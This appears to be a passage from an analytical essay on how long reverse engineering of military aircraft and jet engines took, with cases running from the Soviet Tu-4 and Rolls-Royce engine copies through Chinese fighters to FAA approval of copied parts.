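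The engine was the most important exception. The B-29 used the 2,200-horsepower Wright R-3350. Soviet factories had been building and modifying Wright engines under licence since before the war, and the designer Arkadiy Shvetsov already had a large engine from the same line of development. His ASh-73TK produced at least 2,300 horsepower. Tupolev let him use it and so avoided copying what was probably the hardest component. Shvetsov's team did copy the parts in which Soviet industry was furthest behind, including the turbochargers, ignition magnetos and heat-resistant bearings. The Soviet engine overheated and caught fire, as the American one had.

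Soviet designers also replaced the American machine guns with heavier cannon, eventually of 23 mm calibre. They already had good guns of their own, so they did not need to copy the American ones.

The Soviet Union therefore had more to work from than the aircraft themselves. It had the Wright licences and the manuals found aboard, and its intelligence services had collected photographs and stolen technical papers on the B-29 as early as 1942. FAS also lists a defector's claim that the Soviet Union had partial sets of blueprints in 1943. If it did, they can't have been very complete, because a thousand draughtsmen still spent months drawing the aircraft again.

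### Whether copying saved time

The Soviet Union took about as long to copy the B-29 as the United States took to develop it. The US Army ordered the first B-29 prototypes in August 1940, and FAS's *B-29 Superfortress* dates the maiden flight to 21 September 1942, 25 months later. The Tu-4 first flew 23 months after it was ordered. B-29s first went into combat on 5 June 1944, 45 months after the order. At the same point in the Tu-4 program, March 1949, Soviet regiments were just starting to receive the aircraft in numbers.

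The two programmes were also at a similar stage when their aircraft first flew. Boeing flew its prototype before engineers had designed many of the key systems. The comparison is a little unfair to the Soviet engineers, though, because Boeing could order advanced components from the richest industry in the world, while Tupolev's suppliers had to catch up with that industry before they could deliver. Making the parts was the harder task for the Soviets, and having a B-29 to copy sped up this work much less than the design work.

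A fairer test is how long the Soviet Union would have taken to build its own bomber. Tupolev was already designing one, called Aircraft 64. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, says he had a preliminary design by August 1944 for a bomber that could carry ten tonnes of bombs 5,000 kilometres. Stalin cancelled the project when he ordered the copy, by which time it was behind schedule and still had no modern bombing or navigation equipment. According to Ingenium, the Soviet long-range bomber force did not expect a home-grown aircraft of this kind in service until the early 1950s. If that forecast was right, copying saved between one and four years.

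Tupolev doubted that copying the whole aircraft was the best approach. His colleague Leonid Kerber, whose memoir is the main source for life inside the project, recalled that Tupolev wanted to put the latest Western technology into a design of his own. This was a serious alternative, because equipment problems were holding up Aircraft 64, and the captured B-29s contained working examples of the equipment it needed. His engineers could have designed the airframe for Soviet sheet metal from the start and avoided the argument over how to match American sheet measured in sixteenths of an inch.

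Stalin argued for an exact copy on the grounds that one change leads to another. A heavier wing needs more power, which uses more fuel, and soon the engineers are designing a new aircraft. A fixed model also let hundreds of factories work at the same time, since each could trust that its part would fit the others. There is no way to test whether he was right, but the equipment factories finished last, and they would have had the same work whether or not the aircraft was an exact copy.

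### Fear and priority

Everyone on the project knew that failure would be punished. Tupolev had been arrested in 1937 on an absurd charge of selling aircraft designs to Germany and had spent years designing bombers as a prisoner. Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, now supervised his work. At Tupolev's suggestion, each ministry named a senior official, often a deputy minister, who had to explain any late or faulty part to Beria in person. People worked 12 to 14 hours a day, and in the worst periods some had one day off a month.

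This arrangement got the attention of ministries that might otherwise have given aircraft parts low priority. Fear also led the engineers to waste effort. According to Kerber, they reproduced a repair patch on the fuselage and the exact colour of the interior paint so that the police could not accuse them of disobeying Stalin. The staff were offered rewards as well as threatened, as Tupolev's deputy, Dmitry Markov, was good at getting them housing and consumer goods.

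The project's priority probably mattered more than the threats. The government cancelled all of the Kazan factory's other work. The timing was also lucky, because the end of the war had left much of the aircraft industry with little to do. Soviet factories built 8,644 combat aircraft in the first quarter of 1945 and 1,239 in the last. The factories lost 75,000 skilled workers in the second half of that year, but the aircraft ministry was receiving tens of thousands of machine tools and presses taken from Germany. A country at full production would have had to give up many other aircraft to free the same engineers and workshops.

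Even with fear and priority driving the work, the first aircraft flew 11 months after the ministry's deadline of June 1946. Stalin got his bombers for the August 1947 parade, but only by using aircraft that his air force would not accept. The first acceptable one came 34 months after the order, close to the three years Tupolev had given as his minimum.

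## Materials and manufacturing processes in copied jet engines

Soviet engineers did not have to copy the B-29's piston engine because their factories already built a similar one, but they had no equivalent of the best British jet engines. The first Soviet-designed turbojet to reach testing, the TR-1, was disappointing, and Soviet copies of wartime German engines wore out quickly. In 1947 the Soviet Union bought engines from Rolls-Royce and copied them. The first copy ran less than eleven months after the decision to copy them, but its turbine blades stretched in service. China later had similar trouble copying engines, even though it had the makers' drawings.

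### Why turbine blades are hard to copy

A turbojet compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, a wheel of small blades that drives the compressor. In the Rolls-Royce Derwent V, one of the engines the Soviet Union bought, the gas reached the turbine at about 850 °C and the wheel turned almost 15,000 times a minute. At that speed, 50 grams of blade 25 centimetres from the axis would pull on the blade's root with about 60,000 times its weight, equal to a three-tonne load.

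Under these conditions metal creeps, which means that it slowly and permanently stretches under a steady load. A blade that creeps too far rubs against the casing or breaks. Engineers often estimate how long a part will last under a given load with the Larson–Miller relation,

T × (20 + log₁₀ t) = constant,

where T is the temperature in kelvin and t is the number of hours to failure. If a blade lasts 100 hours at 800 °C, it will last only about 32 hours at 825 °C. A substitute alloy that tolerates just 25 degrees less heat than the original therefore loses two-thirds of the blade's life.

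Measuring the blade does not help much in making one that resists creep. The Derwent's blades were made of Nimonic 80, a British alloy of mostly nickel and chromium. During heat treatment, small additions of titanium and aluminium form tiny particles that help the metal resist creep. As with the steel shaft, chemical analysis reveals the ingredients but not the heat treatment. The size of the metal's crystals, or grains, also matters, because hot metal creeps partly by sliding along the boundaries between them.

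Later engines added more steps of this kind. *Жаропрочные сплавы и стали* (VIAM, 2012), a history by Russia's aviation materials institute, reports that cast alloys of the 1960s let Soviet blades run 200 degrees hotter than the best forged alloy. Casting was also practically the only way to make blades with intricate internal cooling passages. In 1983 a new coating quadrupled the life of the turbine blades in the RD-33, a fighter engine, and in 1987 an improved coating raised it to ten times the original, with almost no change in the blades' shape.

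A copier could cut up one of these blades and analyse the coating, but would then need a machine to apply it. VIAM started work on the process in 1975 and had designed the machine by 1978, and the first three machines were built in 1981. VIAM was developing something new, so a copier who already knew the result might have been faster. But most of those years were spent on equipment that a copier could not see by examining a finished blade.

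### The Derwent and the Nene

On 15 February 1947, the Soviet government decided to copy two Rolls-Royce engines, the Derwent V and the larger Nene, before it had received either. The date comes from *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* (Placha Hetman, 2020), a Polish account of both copies. A delegation that included the engine designer Vladimir Klimov and a metallurgist had toured British factories that winter. Its report particularly praised Nimonic 80, so the Soviet engineers knew from the start which material they had to match. The first ten Derwents left England on 21 March.

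Klimov's bureau produced metric drawings and analysed the Derwent's materials fairly quickly. Finding a replacement for Nimonic 80 was harder. The metallurgists settled on the alloy KhN 80T, which matched Nimonic's other properties at high temperature but not its resistance to creep. A short strength test can miss this difference because creep takes hours to show.

The Soviet copy of the Derwent, called the RD-500, first ran on 31 December 1947. It burned fuel unevenly, which cracked its combustion chambers, and Placha Hetman blames Soviet engineers for simplifying the fuel system. The engineers fixed the fault by September 1948, when the engine passed a 100-hour state test. The copy took about ten and a half months to first run and 19 months to be accepted.

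After the engine was accepted, the factory still rejected more than 30 per cent of the blades, partly because the grains had recrystallised during manufacture. Placha Hetman describes the rejected blades as castings, whereas VIAM says that manufacturers forged blades from Nimonic 80. If both are right, the Soviet factory used a different process as well as a different alloy. Blades that passed inspection still stretched in service, and engines rarely lasted the promised 100 hours between overhauls, while the British original was rated for 125. The engine that passed the state test was probably better made than the average production engine.

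The labour needed to build each engine fell much faster than the blade problems diminished. An RD-500 took 20,000 man-hours to build in 1947, about 7,900 at the next recorded date and 4,700 by March 1949. Placha Hetman dates the 7,900 figure to November 1947, but November 1948 is more likely, since the first engine did not run until the end of 1947. Two factories built 859 engines before production stopped around 1950.

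Something similar happened at Moscow's Plant No. 45, which gave its number to the Nene copy, the RD-45. An informant's report in the CIA's *Aircraft Engine Plant No. 45 in Moscow* describes two-man teams making blades by hand. Each team made five a day in 1946 and had a quota of roughly 35 to 40 a shift in 1948. The report does not identify the engine, and the 1946 blades can't have been for a Nene copy, but workers clearly got much faster at making blades.

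The Nene copy also had metallurgical problems, and Klimov's engineers redesigned it as the VK-1, with larger combustion chambers and about 10 per cent more airflow. According to the Spanish aviation museum society AAMA (2026), the Soviet government authorised production in December 1948, although the engine could run only 25 hours between overhauls. The reference site redstar.gr gives a service life of 100 to 200 hours, presumably for later engines. The Soviet Union improved the engine during production and built more than 9,500.

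Rolls-Royce first ran the Nene in October 1944, less than six months after it began the design. Soviet engineers took longer than that to build and run a copy of the smaller Derwent, but Rolls-Royce already had the alloy, its suppliers and several years of experience with similar engines.

### Popular accounts of the copying

Some popular accounts overstate how many Nenes Britain sold. MAPS Air Museum's *Kilmov VK 1F* (2024) says the British government authorised the export of 40. Placha Hetman gives two figures for the Nenes the Soviet Union bought, 15 and 25, and says it also bought 30 Derwents. Even 15 Nenes were enough for Klimov's engineers to take some apart and run others.

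The MiG-15, the fighter that made the Nene copy famous, first flew on 30 or 31 December 1947, about nine months after the first engines left England. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Jet that Shocked the West*, the prototypes used engines bought from Rolls-Royce, so the flight does not prove that the copy was ready, although it is often treated as proof. The article draws on the aviation historian Ilya Grinberg, who says the early Soviet copies had imprecise tolerances and substandard materials in highly stressed parts. The magazine reports that their time to failure "was measured in hours".

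The magazine also says Britain offered to license production, but Placha Hetman says Britain sold the engines without a licence. The second account fits better with the fact that Rolls-Royce later tried to claim more than £200 million in fees.

The Soviet Union had no licence, but it had more than the engines themselves to work from. Seventeen Soviet engineers trained at the Rolls-Royce factory in Derby. The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* says that the Soviet Union received technical documentation with the engines, and Placha Hetman says that Soviet spies obtained more. A copier with only the engines would probably have needed longer than 19 months.

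### The WP-6

China's young engine industry started well. According to Alpha Defense's *The Dragons Combustion Chamber* (2026), the government told a factory in January 1954 to produce the M-11, a small Soviet piston engine with 2,684 components, by the third quarter of 1955. The factory finished in August 1954, after about seven months.

The WP-6, the Chinese version of the Soviet RD-9B jet engine, had 2,521 parts. It failed its tests in 1958 and was not approved until 1963. The two engines' parts may have been counted differently, but the number of parts clearly doesn't explain why one engine took months and the other took years.

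China produced both engines with Soviet help. *China's Approach to Technology Acquisition*, by the RAND analyst Heymann (1975), is the fullest early account of that help. Soviet engineers refitted the aircraft and engine plants in north-eastern China, and their ministry supplied licences, drawings and production tooling. Chinese workers moved from assembling knock-down kits to making components and then whole aircraft.

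China succeeded in building the VK-1 engine as the WP-5, and by mid-1959 its factories were turning out 25 fighters a month with entirely Chinese-made engines. The WP-6 had 46 per cent more parts than the WP-5, but the type of part probably mattered more to the difficulty of making it. The WP-5 compressed air with one large wheel, while the WP-6 used successive rows of small blades, each of which had to be the right shape. According to Heymann, the Chinese were still struggling to learn how to make the WP-6 in 1960, under close Soviet supervision.

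That August the Soviet Union withdrew its experts from China. Those at Shenyang, where China was preparing to build the WP-6 and the fighter it would power, took their blueprints with them. China therefore had Soviet help for about two of the five years between the failed tests and approval.

### The Spey under licence

In 1973 China opened negotiations with Rolls-Royce for the Spey, a more efficient type of jet engine called a turbofan. The Spey would be harder to build than the RD-9B because it ran hotter. Heymann puts the temperature of the gas entering the turbine at about 900 °C in the RD-9B and about 1,090 °C in the Spey. He listed stronger alloys for the hot parts and internally air-cooled blades among the techniques China had yet to master.

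Heymann thought production might begin within two or three years if China accepted a complete package of drawings, equipment, materials, components and training. He expected it to take much longer if China insisted on self-reliance. China signed a licence in December 1975 and received documents, tooling, technical help and finished engines. The factory at Xi'an had built its first engines by 1979, not much later than Heymann had forecast.

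But those engines depended on imported parts and materials. China did not approve the WS-9, a version made entirely in China, until about 2003, some 28 years after it signed the licence. Rolls-Royce could supply drawings and show workers how to use the tools, but Chinese mills and foundries still had to make the alloys and rough castings consistently enough for the engine. In this case the documents and tooling shortened the process phase but did not remove it.

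The 28 years also include a long period when China did not urgently need the engine. The aircraft it eventually powered, the JH-7 fighter-bomber, did not fly until 1988, and China built few of them at first. Around 2000 China bought second-hand Speys from Britain, which suggests that its own were not ready and that buying them was cheaper. The delay would probably have been shorter if the air force had wanted hundreds of Speys in 1980.

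The DC-3 airliner had no part as demanding as a cooled turbine blade, but the Soviet Union had also been unable to produce it immediately from a full package. Heymann reports that the country received 6,485 templates, 350 dies and 50 sets of raw materials, yet took almost four years to complete the first Soviet-built aircraft.

### The WS-10

China began developing the WS-10, a turbofan for its heavy fighters, in the mid-1980s. The design was partly based on foreign engines. Its designers reportedly drew on the core of the CFM56, a Franco-American airliner engine, and from the 1990s they could also examine the AL-31F, which came with the Russian fighters that China bought.

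China approved the WS-10 engine for production in 2005, but early units were unreliable. In 2009 the head of the state aircraft company admitted that the engine's quality was still unsatisfactory. Saunders and Wiseman wrote in 2011 that China's two most modern fighters in production still relied on imported Russian engines.

Chinese state media reported in 2018 that the WS-10's life had risen from 800 to 1,500 hours thanks to new single-crystal turbine blades, which have no grain boundaries along which the metal can slide. The air force's choices support the claim, though state media have a reason to praise a Chinese engine. By 2020 the air force was putting the WS-10 in the J-10C, a single-engine aircraft that will usually be lost if its engine fails.

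In 2025 and 2026, the WS-10 remained the main engine for China's new heavy fighters, while a more powerful engine, the WS-15, appeared to be starting to replace it in the J-20 stealth fighter. China had taken about 20 years to get the WS-10 approved and more than 30 to produce a version that its air force would trust in a single-engined fighter.

| Engine | Main help available | Start | First engine | Acceptance |
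|---|---|---|---|---|
| RD-500 | Purchased engines, some documents and training | February 1947 | December 1947 | September 1948 |
| WP-6 | Soviet licence, tooling and advisers until 1960 | By 1958 | By 1958 | 1963 |
| WS-9 | British licence, tooling and training | December 1975 | By 1979, with imported parts | About 2003, all-Chinese version |
| WS-10 | Foreign engines to study | Mid-1980s | Before 2005 | 2005, but unreliable for years afterwards |

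### Political turmoil and thin funding

The Chinese delays may have had more to do with politics and the economy than with materials. The WP-6 failed its tests during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrialisation, when many factories ignored technical standards. The Soviet withdrawal, a famine and an economic collapse followed. Heymann thinks the loss of Soviet help could have stopped aircraft production for a year or two, but not for more than three. The wider economy was visibly recovering by 1962, but fighter production did not resume until 1964.

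His main explanation is that the leadership had moved resources to nuclear weapons and rockets. China built a uranium conversion plant, a plutonium reactor and a gaseous diffusion plant in the same hard years. The rocket programme also needed propulsion engineers, and China had few of them. This is good evidence that the WP-6 could have been ready before 1963 if the government had given it the same priority.

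It is weaker evidence about why the engine failed in 1958. The industry was increasing WP-5 output at about that time, under the same government and with the same Soviet advisers. Heymann believes the aircraft industry was largely shielded from the Great Leap. He was writing from outside China with little access to its factories, so he may have underestimated the damage, but turmoil alone doesn't explain why one engine went into production and the other failed. The WP-5's head start must account for some of the difference, and its simpler compressor probably accounts for much of the rest.

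The Soviet copies are a useful comparison because they had high priority and no similar political upheaval. Their makers had trouble with blades but still got an engine accepted in 19 months, though the Derwent's blades were much simpler than the Spey's. Politics could therefore account for several years of the WP-6's delay, although the blades would have been a problem anyway.

The WS-10 was developed mostly during decades of rapid economic growth, so turmoil is a poor explanation for its slow development. Limited funding is a better explanation. The defence publisher Janes reports that the State Council began a "Two Engines" plan for aircraft engines and gas turbines in 2013, and that it became a national priority in the five-year plan for 2016–20. The reported near-doubling of the WS-10's life came during that five-year plan. More money earlier would probably have helped, but much of it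 would have had to go on the same slow work on alloys, casting and blades.

By 2011 China was building the J-11B, a fighter it had derived from Russia's Su-27 through joint production and reverse engineering, but it was still buying the engines from Russia. A general shortage of money cannot explain why the engine lagged behind the rest of the aircraft.

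## Chinese copies of Soviet fighters, with and without documents

China has built eight combat aircraft from Soviet designs, with very different amounts of help. For its first jet fighter it had drawings, kits and resident Soviet engineers. For one bomber it had no licence, and for its first carrier fighter it had a single second-hand prototype. Because the help varied while a few state factories, mainly the one at Shenyang, did most of the work, the aircraft are a rough natural experiment in how much documents and helpers shorten a copying delay.

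In the table, J stands for a fighter and H for a bomber. The start of work is the date when China obtained a licence or, if it had none, when it started the project or acquired the aircraft to copy. Most of the dates come from Saunders and Wiseman, who could use official Chinese histories that did not exist when Heymann wrote in 1975.

| Access | Aircraft (original) | Work began | First flight of a Chinese-built example | Accepted or in regular production |
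|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, kits and Soviet advisers | J-5 (MiG-17) | 1954–55 | July 1956 | In volume by 1959 |
| Documents, but help refused at first | J-6 (MiG-19) | 1957 | December 1958 | 1963 |
| Documents and kits, but advisers left early | H-6 (Tu-16) | 1957 | December 1968 | Soon afterwards |
| Kits and incomplete documents | J-7 (MiG-21) | 1961 | January 1966 | Small numbers from 1967, approved 1979 |
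| Finished aircraft, no licence | H-5 (Il-28) | 1963 | About 1966 | 1967 |
| Documents, kits and Russian technicians | J-11 (Su-27) | 1996 | About 1998 | About 2002 |
| Experience with the J-11, no permission | J-11B (Su-27) | 2002–03 | Uncertain | 2008 |
| One prototype and experience with the J-11 | J-15 (Su-33) | About 2000 | August 2009 | About 2013 |

### The J-5 and J-6

For the J-5, the Soviet Union gave the Shenyang factory manufacturing documents, two finished MiG-17s to use as patterns and 15 knock-down kits. The plan called for a Chinese-built fighter by the end of 1957, and the first one flew on 19 July 1956. It had a Chinese-made engine, but other parts probably still came from the Soviet Union, because Heymann dates the first entirely Chinese production to 1959. Even with all this help, China took about three years after the first flight to make the whole aircraft itself.

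The documents were only part of that help, since Soviet engineers had also re-equipped the factory and trained its staff. In a companion study of how China acquired technology, Heymann concluded that importing whole plants would raise industrial productivity more than copying prototypes would. The J-5 fits that conclusion, but we can't infer from it how well the factory would have done with the documents alone.

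The J-6 had nearly the same advantages. Moscow transferred the manufacturing rights for the supersonic MiG-19 in 1957, and its advisers were still in China. But during the Great Leap Forward the factory decided to make its own tooling and assemble the aircraft without the advisers. Managers dropped rules they had adopted from Soviet practice and pushed for quantity. By 1960, staff at the engine factory had reportedly not translated more than a third of the Soviet technical data.

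The J-6 reached its first flight quickly, in December 1958 according to Airforce Technology, a trade website, but the fighters Shenyang built from then until 1961 were so poor that it never delivered them to the air force or navy. These fighters are strong evidence against Heymann's view that the Great Leap largely spared the industry, and they suggest that Soviet supervision was looser than he thought.

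Heymann also lists prototypes of light aircraft that, according to Chinese claims, students and workers at other workshops in China built in 48 to 100 days. Most were modified Soviet designs with standard Soviet engines, and only one went into series production.

Shenyang eventually scrapped its jigs, the frames that hold parts in position during assembly. An unsigned account on Weapons and Warfare says the factory made new ones with Soviet help and resumed production in 1961. If so, it accepted the help it had earlier refused, probably shortly before most of the advisers left in August 1960. Its managers also drew up ten standards for a new series of prototypes, and in 1963 one of the prototypes met the state's requirements for mass production. The fighter entered service that year according to Pima Air & Space Museum's *Shenyang J-6A (MIG-19PF) Farmer*, or in September 1964 according to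 Airforce Technology.

Quality fell again during the Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966. By the early 1970s China had to take apart and rebuild hundreds of substandard J-6s. Its factories had had the documents for more than a decade and had already shown they could build the aircraft properly, but they had lost the inspection and discipline that made the documents useful.

### The J-7's missing documents

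China licensed the MiG-21 in 1961 and received three finished aircraft and 20 kits. Cooperation ended the next year, before all the documents had arrived. The MiG-21 has a movable cone in its nose that controls airflow into the engine at supersonic speed. Saunders and Wiseman report that the documents lacked information about the intake, so Chinese engineers developed their own movable cone for an improved version, the J-7I. They could measure the cone on a parked MiG-21, but those measurements would not have shown how far it should move at each speed.

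The factory began assembling J-7s from Chinese-made parts in early 1964, according to FAS, and the first one flew on 17 January 1966. Heymann reports that China also examined a newer version of the MiG-21 that year after diverting a few from trains carrying Soviet weapons to North Vietnam. A second factory, at Chengdu, began making the J-7I in June 1967, but only in small numbers.

According to Heymann, Chinese factories were building the J-7 in series by 1969 and exported a few to Albania soon afterwards. Production therefore started well before 1979, when Saunders and Wiseman say China first approved the fighter for serial production. That approval may have been for the J-7II, a further improved version that appeared in 1978. The copying delay was about five years to the first flight and six to eight years to limited production. The eighteen-year delay to formal approval is a poor measure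 of how long the copying took.

### Two bombers

The H-5 and H-6 are the pair that least supports the idea that documents determine how fast a product can be copied. China got a licence in 1957 for the larger H-6, a copy of the Tu-16. It received two production aircraft, a complete kit and a partly assembled one, and Soviet technicians helped set up production. More than 1,500 skilled workers moved from Shenyang to a new factory at Xi'an to build the H-6. The first one made in China flew on 24 December 1968, 11 years after the licence.

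China had no licence for the Il-28 bomber when the Soviet advisers left. It decided in 1963 to reverse engineer the aircraft, and the resulting H-5 entered service about four years later, in 1967.

The H-5 was much easier to build than a copy of the Tu-16. The Tu-16 weighed more than three times as much as the Il-28 and needed large engines of a kind China had never made. The Il-28 used the VK-1, which China was already producing for the J-5. Workers at Harbin had also been repairing Il-28s since the 1950s. Repair crews strip an aircraft down, learn which parts wear out and usually have maintenance manuals. The engineers lacked the production drawings, but they knew the original better than most copiers do. They also changed the design significantly, so they did not have to match every Soviet part.

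### From J-11 kits to the J-11B

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia needed money from arms sales. In 1996 it licensed Shenyang to build 200 Su-27s, as the J-11, for $2.7 billion, though Cheung and colleagues date the agreement to 1995. Manufacturing documents and the first kits arrived in 1997.

Shenyang assembled its first two J-11s from finished Russian parts, but so badly that Russian technicians had to rebuild them. The factory had been building jet fighters for four decades, and no famine or political campaign was disrupting its work. Of the eight aircraft, the J-11 provides the clearest evidence that an experienced factory with documents may still need people who have done the job before.

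The factory completed only five aircraft in its first three years, but by 2002 it was building them to a high standard. How fast output rose is less certain. Saunders and Wiseman say Shenyang built 20 more by 2003 and had delivered 95 by late 2004, which would mean about 70 in less than two years. The figure of 20 may have been a yearly rate rather than a total, since Cheung and colleagues say the plant reached its maximum output in the early 2000s.

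Assembly gradually turned into manufacturing as Shenyang learned to make more of the parts and the Russian supplier left those parts out of the kits. Russia accepted this, but the contract did not allow China to make the engines, radar or avionics (the aircraft's electronic systems). As long as Russia supplied those, it could control how many J-11s China built.

Around 2002–03, Chinese engineers secretly began reverse engineering the Su-27's equipment to develop their own version, the J-11B. They took four years to produce three prototypes, and the fighter entered service in 2008. They gave the J-11B a Chinese radar and Chinese missiles rather than trying to reproduce everything in the original. Cheung and colleagues report that China defended it as a new aircraft because of its improved avionics and composite materials.

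People in the Chinese defence industry said that about 90 per cent of the J-11B's parts and subsystems were Chinese designs. Saunders and Wiseman doubt this because Russian authorities have arrested several Chinese citizens since 2008 for trying to smuggle out Su-27 parts. The arrests are weak evidence, as China also needed spares for the Su-27s it had bought complete. The J-11B did depend on Russian engines at first.

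The J-11B took five or six years from the start of the reverse engineering, or 12 from the licence. Twelve years is the better estimate for a copier starting without help, but it is probably still too low, because Shenyang spent the first half of that period learning from Russian kits, documents and technicians. China also lost some of its access to Russian technology because of the project. Russia cancelled the rest of the J-11 order, and Saunders and Wiseman wrote in 2011 that it had refused any substantive deal to transfer aviation technology since 2006. The two governments settled the dispute in the early 2010s.

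### The J-15

China could not get the Su-33, the carrier-based version of the Su-27, from Russia on terms it liked, so around 2000 it acquired a prototype from Ukraine. Engineers used it as the template for the J-15, which first flew about nine years later, in August 2009. The J-15 made its first landings on China's aircraft carrier in November 2012, and production aircraft were reaching the navy by about the end of 2013, slightly earlier than Saunders and Wiseman had expected.

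Shenyang had more than the prototype to work from, although this looks like the purest case among the fighters of copying from a physical example alone. The Su-33 shares much of its structure and many of its systems with the Su-27, for which Shenyang had Russian documents and a working production line. The engineers mainly had to learn from the prototype what made the naval version different, such as its folding wings, stronger landing gear and arresting hook.

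The work may also have taken less than nine years. It is not clear when serious development began, and China had no carrier ready for the fighter until 2012, so a copy finished before then could have operated only from airfields.

### What the comparison can show

More documentation did not consistently mean shorter delays. The unlicensed H-5 took four years and the licensed H-6 took eleven. The J-6 had better documents than the J-7 but took about as long to reach usable production. The aircraft also differed in difficulty and in how well the workers knew them, and politics affected some much more than others. Eight cases are far too few to separate these causes.

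The timing of the upheavals makes some figures more useful than others. The Great Leap Forward and the Soviet withdrawal disrupted the J-6 and H-6 almost from the start, while most of the H-5's development took place in the calmer years between 1963 and 1966. The J-7 first flew a few months before the Cultural Revolution began, so that campaign can't explain the five years before the flight. It could explain much of the 13 years between the flight and approval, since the movement attacked intellectuals, including aircraft engineers.

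Heymann thought the Cultural Revolution disrupted aircraft production only briefly. In his account, output rose sharply between 1969 and 1971, then fell even more sharply in 1972. But he was measuring quantity, not quality. China later rebuilt hundreds of J-6s, which suggests that many of the aircraft he counted were defective.

Changes within a single programme are more informative than comparisons between aircraft. Shenyang had Soviet documents for the J-6 both when its fighters were unusable and when they met the standard in 1963. It had Russian documents for the J-11 both before and after the technicians rebuilt its first two aircraft. In each programme the factory improved because it changed its methods, and outside experts seem to have helped. They were not always necessary, since Shenyang finished correcting the J-6 after most of the Soviet advisers had left. The J-5 programme had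 advisers throughout and avoided the years of waste.

### Arriving with an old aircraft

A design is already some years old when copying begins, and it ages further before the copy enters service. The Su-27 had been in service for 11 years when China obtained its licence in 1996. The J-11B arrived 12 years later, so China's air force received a heavily updated version of a 23-year-old fighter. Even if Shenyang had mastered the Su-27 on the day it signed the licence, the basic design would have been 11 years old. Exporters often create this initial lag deliberately by selling their previous generation of aircraft or a weakened version of the current one.

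The MiG-21 was fairly new when China licensed it, but it became outdated largely while China was learning to build it. By 1979 the US Air Force was flying the F-15 and receiving the F-16. Saunders and Wiseman describe China's best aircraft of the period as "effectively obsolete as soon as they rolled off the production line".

An obsolete fighter takes about as much effort to copy as it would have when it was new, but it is worth less against an opponent with newer aircraft, whereas a fuel can copied three years late still holds as much fuel. Copying old fighters also occupied engineers who could have been working on something newer. In 1971 China's military leadership ordered research on some 27 new types of aircraft, while the industry was still struggling to build designs from the 1950s.

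Late copies were still useful in large numbers and against weaker opponents. By 1973 Pakistan had about 112 Chinese-built MiG-19s. Its pilots reported outmanoeuvring more advanced fighters in them, although the aircraft had a short range and was due back in China, presumably for overhaul, after only 300 flying hours. China later fitted J-7s with British radar and displays and sold the export version to five countries. The Chinese air force kept the J-6 until the end of the 1990s.

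Copying kept China from falling much further behind but did little to close the gap. Heymann put its aircraft industry about 20 years behind the West in 1975, and Saunders and Wiseman put it 15 to 20 years behind in 2011. The later estimate was probably too pessimistic, because Saunders and Wiseman assumed that China's first stealth fighter would not be operational until about 2020, and it entered service around 2017.

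When China needed better fighters quickly, it bought them. Russia agreed in 1998 to sell it the Su-30MKK, a more advanced relative of the Su-27, and the first ten entered service in December 2000. China had 80 of them by the end of 2001, seven years before the J-11B was ready.

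## Testing and approving a copied part

A copied product is of little use until somebody accepts it, as the Shenyang factory found when its J-6 fighters were rejected. Histories of weapons rarely record how long each test of a copy took or how long its makers waited for a decision. Aircraft spare parts provide better evidence about the qualification phase, because firms routinely copy them from finished examples and the authorities publish their rules. The usual motive is price. When only one company makes a part, it can charge far more than the part costs to make, and a second supplier may be able to undercut it without seeing the original drawings.

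### The FAA's procedure

In the United States, a firm that wants to sell copied parts for civil aircraft needs a Parts Manufacturer Approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *Part Manufacturer Approval Procedures* (2023) give a firm without a licence two routes. The first is to prove that its design is identical to the original in every respect, which normally requires the original drawings. FAA engineers reject such applications if they rely only on reverse engineering, because a copier probably cannot show that the tolerances and manufacturing processes are the same. The copier must then use the second route, test and computation, which means showing that the part itself meets the airworthiness rules, usually by comparing it with the original.

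The firm has to work out what would happen if the part failed, because the FAA demands more evidence when a failure would be dangerous. The firm must also check the original's safety record. If the FAA has ordered airlines to remove the original, the FAA rejects a copy unless the firm can show that it has fixed the problem, because an exact copy would have the same fault.

The firm then takes several originals apart, measures them and has a laboratory identify the alloy, grain structure, heat treatment and coatings. It uses the results to prepare drawings and process specifications detailed enough for an inspector to check a finished part against. FAA engineers review the test plan and may ask for more tests. For complicated parts, the firm may have to run the copy and the original side by side in an engine or a realistic substitute for one. Parts that airlines must scrap after a fixed period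 of use typically also need fatigue tests to establish the length of that period.

After the design is approved, a separate FAA office must examine the factory's quality system and check that its parts match the design before the firm can sell them. Once approved to sell, the firm must keep investigating and reporting any problems the parts cause in service.

The FAA has reason not to rely on measurements alone. Its 2025 guidance on copying engine parts, *Geometry and Dimensional Considerations for Comparative Test and Analysis for Turbine Engine*, reports that some copied parts had unintended differences in shape that nobody detected until they affected engines in service. If the root of a copied turbine blade varies even slightly more than the original did, it can press too hard on the disc that holds it, and the blade or the disc may crack.

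A copier's drawing can allow parts unlike any original even if every measurement is accurate. Suppose a slot and the rib beside it are either both slightly high or both slightly low on each original. If the copier records only the highest and lowest position of each, the drawing will allow a high slot next to a low rib, which no original had.

### How many samples are enough

The maker of the steel shaft discussed earlier might accept any bearing seat diameter from 20.000 to 20.020 millimetres, a tolerance of 0.020 millimetres. Unless the copier provides further evidence, the FAA does not let the copy's tolerance extend beyond the smallest and largest originals in the copier's sample.

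The table shows how much of the maker's tolerance a random sample would reveal on average. In the second column, the maker's shafts are spread evenly across the permitted range. In the third, they follow a bell curve centered on that range, which is six standard deviations wide.

| Shafts measured | Share revealed, even spread | Share revealed, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 19% |
| 10 | 82% | 51% |
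| 30 | 94% | 68% |

A copier who measures only two original shafts and assumes that their sizes follow a bell curve would have to grind every seat to within about 0.004 millimetres, although the original maker allows 0.020. Measuring more originals would allow a looser tolerance, which makes the copy easier to manufacture.

The shafts should also come from different production lots. If the maker reset the grinder between lots, one lot might run from 20.002 to 20.006 millimetres and another from 20.014 to 20.018. A copier who measured thirty shafts from the first lot would find a range of only 0.004 millimetres. The FAA's 2025 draft *Sample Size Considerations for Comparative Test and Analysis for Turbine Aircraft Engine* proposes at least ten parts from each of three lots as an acceptable minimum for dimensions and simple material properties.

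A copier who measures a few shafts and fits a bell curve to calculate the rest of the range may accept shafts that are too large. The original maker's inspectors may have scrapped every shaft above 20.020 millimetres, but the curve would continue past that limit, and the copier would sell shafts that the maker would have scrapped.

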